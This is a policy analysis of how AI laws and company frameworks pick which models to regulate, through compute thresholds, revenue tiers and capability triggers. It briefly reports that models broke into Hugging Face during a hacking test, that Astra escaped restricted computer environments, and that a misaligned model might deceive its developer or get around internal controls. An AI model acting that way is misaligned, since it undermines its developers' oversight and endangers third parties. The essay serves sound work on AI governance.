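Compute was a better guide to capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, then accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering.

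The article compares two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 50% on the most difficult problems in the MATH mathematics test. The reasoning model o1, on its high setting, scored 77% and 95%. o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the article argues that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published either compute figure or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so the size of the gain per FLOP is a guess. Part of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer.

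A simple total of training compute can therefore rank models wrongly. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP and no reasoning training, while another uses 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 8×10^23 for reasoning training, a total of 8.8×10^24. The EU threshold covers the first model but not the second, although the second may be much better at science and mathematics.

This problem may partly fade. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about five months rather than four, because pre-training is growing too. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the developer's whole budget. The EU already counts training done after pre-training toward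 its threshold, so a great deal of reasoning training will bring a model closer to the threshold or over it.

Computation at the time of use is harder to capture. A dense model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it generates. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2×10^16, a hundred times as many. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Tools can also improve a model's results without changing its training compute. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

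A regulator can't include the computation used to run a model in a figure that developers calculate before training, because customers decide later how much to use. The regulator can ask developers to test their models with tools and ample thinking time, but it is then relying on the test rather than the compute figure.

### What critics of compute thresholds argue

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based partly on her essay, splits the argument into two steps. The first is that more compute does not necessarily make a model more capable, because data quality and design also matter. The second is that a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, because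 the risk also depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it.

For the first step, the paper cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon with 180 billion. But these comparisons are by number of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a bigger one. They also mostly compare newer models with older ones, which is good evidence that any fixed threshold will go out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models are the most capable.

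Cohere contrasts training compute with birth weight, because doctors have good evidence of how low birth weight relates to harm. Nobody has comparable data on training compute and catastrophes. Many thresholds that regulators use, including the asset thresholds for banks, also lack such data, but its absence is a good reason not to attach severe penalties or bans to the compute figure alone.

Cohere's paper also objected that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators might overlook more immediate dangers. Within a year, about 30 models had exceeded the EU threshold, and the usual complaint became that it covered too many. Cohere develops language models and would gain from lighter rules, but later events have supported its request for thresholds that change over time.

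Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only meant to identify models that deserve a closer look. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on the draft California report by Bommasani and colleagues. LawAI recommended combining the filter with capability tests, exemptions and tiered duties.

This reply deals well with over-inclusion, because a later test can exempt a harmless model above the threshold after some paperwork. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach that test. Anyone who defends compute as a first filter should therefore want a low threshold with light initial duties, and should be wary of raising it just because many of the models above it turn out to be unremarkable.

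Developers can also build highly capable models with less of the compute that counts toward the threshold, often for ordinary commercial reasons such as making a model cheaper to run. Lawmakers can respond by counting more kinds of computation, as the EU does, though each addition makes the total harder to check. They could give reasoning training extra weight, but researchers don't yet understand its contribution well enough to choose the weight. They could also let a regulator designate models below the threshold, which avoids both problems as long as the regulator knows about those models.

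### Who can move the line

US bank supervisors kept their 2011 definition of a model unchanged for fifteen years. They could do so because it used words rather than a numerical threshold. A "quantitative method" in 2011 was still one in 2025, even though computers had become much faster. The definition became hard to apply only when generative AI arrived.

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated much faster than a fixed asset threshold for banks. If a bank's assets grow 5% a year, they roughly double in fifteen years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months and grows by a factor of about a billion in fifteen years.

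LawAI suggests several ways to keep a definition current. A law can state its purpose, so that whoever updates the number knows what it is for. It can also require periodic reviews and assign the updates to a body with the information and expertise to make them.

The AI Act does some of this. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing the whole law again. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make a change necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". If the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computation puts more models over it, which is usually a reason to raise it. The article does not specify how the Commission should weigh these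 two effects.

So far, the pressure in the EU has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting companies rebut the classification. The European Commission planned to brief EU governments in September 2025. In October, its research arm published six studies on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025).

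LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gives low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The low priority for the criteria is unfortunate, because clearer criteria would help the Commission deal with capable models below the threshold, which raising the threshold cannot do.

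Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. It was still unchanged in late July, even though the Commission had the power to change it, a legal duty to keep it current and a year of requests from governments. Leaving the threshold unchanged lets companies plan around a stable number. It also means that the presumption still covers models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which would fall outside it if the threshold rose to 10^26.

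### The American draft bill

The 10^25 figure caused a dispute in Washington in October 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed federal safety rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also had large AI revenues or research spending. Politico then published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the earlier proposals into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

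David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reported that he added at the end of November that the compliance costs would favour well-funded laboratories.

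If leading models take about a hundred times as much compute, Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. The cost of reaching that threshold is also likely to fall. At the rental price used earlier for Llama, 10^25 operations cost about $15 million in 2024. Kumar and Manning used one forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If that forecast held and the rent for each chip stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $2 million by 2028, which many startups could afford.

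But a test of the company's size, like the one in Anthropic's proposal, would exempt nearly all of those startups. A model well behind the frontier can still be more capable than the models that first worried legislators. Sacks's objection is strongest against expensive duties and much weaker against a requirement to notify a regulator and run some tests.

The draft does attach different consequences to different findings. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that it requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026). An unremarkable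 model above the compute line would therefore have to be evaluated but would be unlikely to be blocked.

Safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak. Hashim objected that under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws. The bill's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it could cover models that the state laws leave out. But the override would prevent states from adjusting their own thresholds if the federal one stopped working.

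Hashim's objection to rigid safety standards applies at least as strongly to a compute threshold that only Congress can change. Congress took eight years to raise the $50 billion threshold for banks. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of about 6,500 over eight years.

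## Thresholds on the company as well as the model

California, New York and Illinois already combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's size. Their laws cover developers that train a model above the threshold, and a developer's revenue determines how many duties it has.

### The two-step test

The first step is to define the model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks, so a very large weather model probably wouldn't qualify. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a foundation model that it intends to train with that much compute, even if it hasn't finished or released one.

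The second step applies to the company. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI.

The same two steps appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. CSIS says bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities.

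| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Affiliates | Their revenue counts | Same | Same |
| Models derived from others | Count includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications | Same | Same |
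| Duties of every frontier developer | Short report with each release; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Extra duties of large ones | Published safety framework; risk assessments in release reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | As California, plus a yearly filing, fees and a yearly outside audit |
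| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

The lower tier has very light requirements. A California Assembly analysis described its release report as "high-level", and the enacted list covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the model's dangerous capabilities. All three laws also reserve the civil penalties in the table for large developers, so a small developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under those provisions.

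Illinois has the strictest requirements for the upper tier. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require an independent audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed with them. Outsiders can then see who is missing and ask why, which partly addresses the problem of companies quietly deciding that a law doesn't cover them. California has no such list, and none of the three states will list small frontier developers.

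New York originally chose a different second test. As passed, the RAISE Act applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed that version on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended Act follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

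New York gave up one advantage of a cost test, which is that it can raise the amount of compute needed to enter the law's scope as chips get cheaper. At the 2024 rental price used earlier for Llama, 10^26 operations cost about $150 million, so any model over the compute line would also have passed the cost test. Once the price fell by more than a third, a model just over the compute line would have failed the cost test and fallen outside the law. The revenue line leaves the compute line where it is and only changes what happens to companies whose models exceed it.

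### Companies that build on somebody else's model

The rule on derived models is hard to apply. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The count includes the original training run, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold. This company used only a thousandth of that amount, so it is probably not a frontier developer. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, but the answer seems to be the same.

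If that reading is right, the state laws don't cover a company that removes the refusals from someone else's model, however rich the company is. The EU's one-third compute threshold would not normally cover it either, but EU law lets the regulator consider factors other than compute.

The definitions also don't mention synthetic data or the larger models that a smaller one may learn to imitate. Ball and Ramakrishnan list synthetic data among several questions a compute rule has to settle, along with training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. They warn that states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model covered in one state might not be covered in another.

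### Three companies under the California test

The first hypothetical company is a retailer with $40 billion in revenue that spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI. Its largest model took 6×10^25 operations to train, which is below the compute threshold in California's law. The law doesn't apply to the retailer despite its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

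A start-up with $20 million in revenue that has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations is a frontier developer in the lower tier. Its training run would have cost about $450 million at the 2024 rental price, paid for by investors. If one of those investors controls the start-up, the investor's revenue counts too and could move the start-up into the upper tier. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that affiliates may include major investors. The statute doesn't define control, so it would be hard to decide whether a fund with 40% of the shares and two board seats controls the start-up.

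The last company is a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. The laboratory belongs to a group with $30 billion in revenue, so it counts as a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties. Its model took less compute to train than the start-up's and may well be weaker.

California therefore requires the most from the company with the second-largest model and nothing from the company with the most money. The richest company is exempt because the rules apply first to the model. The difference in how the start-up and the laboratory are treated is harder to justify, because it depends entirely on who owns them.

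### What Congress has proposed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the three state laws. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and largely follows the states' definition of a large developer, but it requires a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

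The upper tier would face closer checking than any state requires. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to verify its compliance and judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would run the scheme, with authorised funding of $100 million a year, according to LawAI.

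Another clause in the draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum expects this clause to affect the three state laws most. The start-up with $20 million in revenue now has basic duties in California. Because of the floor, it would have no federal duties as a frontier developer, and the clause could also remove its California duties, at least those that concern development.

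Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It grew out of the draft and sets requirements by developer size, including model cards (published descriptions of a model), according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) classes it as a testing requirement with obligations for large frontier developers. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action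 as of September. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October is a separate proposal with a lower compute threshold.

### The case for starting with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would reverse the order of the state test and apply the law based on the company's size. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

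They argue, in part, that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI released o3-mini only a few months after the full-size o1. The smaller model matched o1 in mathematics and coding, though it probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. Regulators would have to keep updating a compute threshold to account for changes like that. The list of firms that can spend $1 billion a year on research changes less often, and a legislator without technical training can follow it. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

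A company-based rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. California requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so a broad definition would require a report for every small change, while a narrow one would miss changes that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. The company could then divide its systems into models however it liked without changing what it had to report.

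Their strongest argument concerns dangers that no single model creates. They imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable autonomous agent from which the developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge. The other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be, and both could pass if tested separately. The state laws might not cover the weaker model, because they require a large developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, and the weaker model might fall below that threshold.

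State laws use company size to excuse small companies from duties that their models would otherwise bring, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan use it to bring in everything risky that a large company does, including how it vets staff who could sabotage its safety systems. They regard a mixed approach, in which one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company into scope, as a sensible intermediate step. State laws already partly take this approach, since the frameworks they require must cover internal governance and the security of model weights.

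### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model for months without releasing it, for example to write code, trade on financial markets or help design its successor. A rule based on sales or user numbers would miss such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developer does not intend, could do damage without being released if the developer uses it to help build new models or monitor the company's security.

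The state laws set their scope well, because they cover a developer from when it starts training. Its duties for an internal model then depend on its revenue. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

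A small developer has hardly any duties for an internal model. The release report is due only on deployment, which the laws define as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or testing it. If the start-up used its 3×10^26 model only internally, it would not have to publish anything. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but that term mostly covers cases where someone has already died or been injured, or where a model has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Companies with little revenue are also the most likely to have a powerful model they haven't yet started to sell, so the revenue threshold works least well for the companies whose internal use matters most.

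### Small firms with dangerous models and large firms with safe ones

The table applies four tests to the three invented companies. The assumed totals for annual spending on AI research are $700 million for the start-up, $800 million for the laboratory, and $500 million for the rest of the laboratory's group.

| Company | California | Original RAISE Act | June federal draft | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording |
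|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with a smaller model | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Start-up with a very large model | Lower tier | In | Out | Out |
| Laboratory owned by a large group | Upper tier | In | Probably upper tier | In only if the group's spending counts |

Only the original RAISE Act would have treated the start-up and the laboratory alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would not cover the start-up, and they accept that their approach could cover too few companies. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but they suggest investing heavily in defences and argue that the leading companies would still need oversight for the risks that only their models pose.

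That last point is right, but size still shouldn't be the only test. A developer behind the frontier can do serious harm with one model, and its total spending wouldn't reveal that risk. California's legislators acknowledged in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The opposite error, covering a company whose products add little risk, is also possible, though critics worry about it less. The retailer might spend its $3 billion on shopping assistants that are no more dangerous than products already on sale. The sample wording would still cover it if its research had the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing something with reasoning comparable to a person's. Lawyers could dispute whether it had that aim, which is a matter of judgement. How much this error matters depends on how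 heavy the duties are.

### Compared with bank size tiers

Total assets are a fair measure of how much money a bank's failure could cost, but revenue is a weaker measure of the harm an AI company could do. Revenue is some indication of reach, because a company with $10 billion in sales probably has many customers, and a fault in its model could disrupt all of them at once. However, a single user with a dangerous enough model could cause a catastrophe while paying the company $20 a month or nothing.

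The revenue threshold makes more sense as a measure of what a company can afford. California's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and the Act elsewhere describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers. But revenue is a poor measure even of that, because a start-up with little revenue can afford to write a safety framework if it can raise $450 million for one training run. Spending on AI would be a better test of resources, and the company would know the figure in advance.

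A threshold based on past revenue can lag behind a company's growth. Suppose the start-up has $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company stays in the lower tier until January 2028, although it may have passed $500 million in spring 2027. Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank also lagged behind its growth, and AI companies can grow much faster than banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording handles this better because it includes planned spending for the current year.

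The easiest way for a group to avoid a size test is to spread its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests of common control for this, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. The states' affiliate clause applies the same idea to revenue. California's Act may leave a gap for compute. If one subsidiary trained a model with 7×10^25 operations and its sister company added 5×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the finished model would have taken 1.2×10^26, but neither company would have used that much itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover both companies. California's Act has no such definition, so the state's attorney general would have to rely on other law or on a broad reading of the Act.

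A company can also change tiers when its owner changes. If the group sold the laboratory to its managers, only the laboratory's own revenue would count, so it would probably drop to the lower tier even though its model and computers stayed the same.

None of the three laws defines "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $700 million for access to a model through a cloud company, which keeps 30% and passes on $490 million. The developer is above the threshold if it records the full price and below it if it records only its share. Either treatment can be legitimate, depending on the contract, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the contract that gives the lower figure. Developers seem more likely to do this than to hold back growth to stay just below the threshold, as some banks have. A bank that grows 5% a year gives up little by waiting, but a start-up that doubles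 its sales every year would give up hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid some paperwork.

The bank agencies made an exception to their $30 billion threshold for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. The state laws have no equivalent for a small developer with an unusually dangerous model. However, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Because the Act requires the department to keep the upper tier aimed at well-resourced developers, it could recommend measuring developers by spending instead of revenue, though only the legislature could make the change.

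## Triggers based on what a model can do

Compute, revenue and research spending are proxies for danger. A capability trigger comes closer to measuring it, because it applies extra duties once somebody finds that a model can perform a specified dangerous task, regardless of the model's training cost or owner. So far, the most detailed triggers are in safety frameworks that AI companies have written for themselves.

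### From a harm to a safeguard

A company builds a trigger in five steps. For biological weapons, they might look like this:

1. The company names a harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen that kills thousands of people.
2. It specifies an ability that would make the harm more likely, such as guiding somebody with a basic science education through work that normally takes an expert.
3. It tests for that ability, for example by describing failed experiments to the model and asking what went wrong.
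4. It compares the score with a level it has chosen, such as the score of a good human expert.
5. If the model reaches the level, the company applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft.

The test is still a proxy, because nobody can safely check whether a novice with the model could make a weapon. OpenAI tests laboratory troubleshooting because it suspects that hands-on skill is one of a novice's main obstacles. If the main obstacle is instead getting the materials, a high score is weak evidence of danger. But the score is better evidence than a compute figure, since even a large model is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory if it cannot explain a failed experiment.

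### One trigger in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. The two companies draw their biological lines in similar places:

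| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and use it | Could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| Higher threshold | Could replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help |
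| Test | Not fixed in advance | Named tests with indicative scores |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first biological level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that it has warning before a model reaches a critical capability level.

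A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic suggests reading "otherwise" to mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful because without it, each new model might look like a small improvement on the last one, and no model would ever meet the threshold.

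OpenAI's tests are easier to follow because OpenAI publishes the scores. The table shows the results for its lower biological threshold, taken from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it issued with that model in September.

| Test | Indicative level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
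| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse may still know the answer. That is the right choice for a safety test, since a user who got around the refusal would get the help. Astra reached three of the four levels with refusals counted as correct, but would have reached only two if they had not been counted that way. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, which means keeping trained refusals, blocked answers and account bans in place. It expects these together to frustrate an attacker who needs repeated, tailored help.

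Astra did not reach the indicative level on any of OpenAI's four tests for the higher threshold. Three of them were new and used unpublished experimental data. OpenAI set their levels with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them as it learns more.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent table of levels. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that must set out its evidence and argue whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach is harder to game than a list of scores, and it lets Anthropic use evidence nobody had anticipated when it wrote the policy. But outsiders cannot predict which results would make Anthropic act, so it is also harder to show that the company has ignored a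 result that should have made it act.

The safeguards also differ in strength. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including classifiers that screen for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. At the higher threshold, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard at that point, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

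### A trigger met: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, making it the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level in any category. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

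On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Treating "cannot rule out" as a trigger is sensible, because waiting for proof would leave the most dangerous models least protected while testers argue about the results.

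On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the threshold had been met. The strongest evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts monitored Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Told to break into a widely used browser, Astra succeeded after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra then adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

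The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is also unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have used these points to argue that Astra fell below the threshold, so its decision counts in the company's favour.

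OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, once its leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, though some of its pauses in training were a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved.

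### Capability tests in law

California's law requires large frontier developers to describe the capability thresholds they use, but lets them choose the thresholds. A state with such a law can therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own threshold, but has much less power over a threshold set too high. OpenAI meets the duty to describe its thresholds through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its safety practices under the EU's code of practice.

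The EU has a capability test of its own, since compute only creates a presumption that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" of Article 51. The Commission can designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact match that standard, which the most advanced models set. For this decision it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
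- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- test results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only one of these criteria, which covers test results and related abilities, is about what a model can do. Most of the others are proxies for size or reach. The annex sets no passing score for any test and does not weight the criteria, so the Commission can judge an unusual model on its merits. But a developer whose model is just below the compute threshold will find it hard to predict whether the Commission will designate the model.

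The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders should be able to see when it uses this power. No designation of a model below the compute threshold appears to be public yet, which makes the power less effective at deterring developers from keeping models under the threshold to avoid oversight.

Designation also covers some dangers better than others. Suppose a small model is two years behind the best ones but can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It might exceed OpenAI's High threshold, but its capabilities would not be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Unless it had a great many users, the Commission would have to read the Act loosely to designate it.

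### How far behind the best

The "high-impact" test is relative, because it moves as the best models improve. Other definitions of the frontier are also relative, but their margins differ. The four leading developers that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023 defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that definition covers only a model that beats all existing ones, and excludes a close second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that covers any general-purpose AI "no more than a year behind" the best.

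A one-year margin makes more sense for oversight, since a model six months behind the leader can do nearly as much harm. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to keep updating a numerical threshold. But someone has to decide what counts as a year's progress, and that depends on the test. OpenAI's Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, 0.528 against 0.529. On a test of breaking out of restricted computer environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. A rival model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol would be level with Astra on the first test but far behind on the second.

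A relative threshold can also move without outsiders noticing. If a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use, other companies cannot tell how far behind they are. As with a relative compute threshold, older models drop out of scope when the leaders advance. This matters little for general oversight of frontier companies, which is what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but it is a serious fault in a rule meant to stop people from making weapons.

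### Trouble with the evidence

Test results can come too late to guide safeguards during training. OpenAI discovered Astra's hacking ability only after staff had begun working with the model, so a safeguard that depended on that result could not have protected the earlier stages of training. Testing can also do harm, as it did when models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the break-in and Astra's early results as two signs of growing risk. A cruder trigger, such as a compute threshold, must therefore come before a capability trigger, to determine which models a developer must secure and test before anyone knows what they can do.

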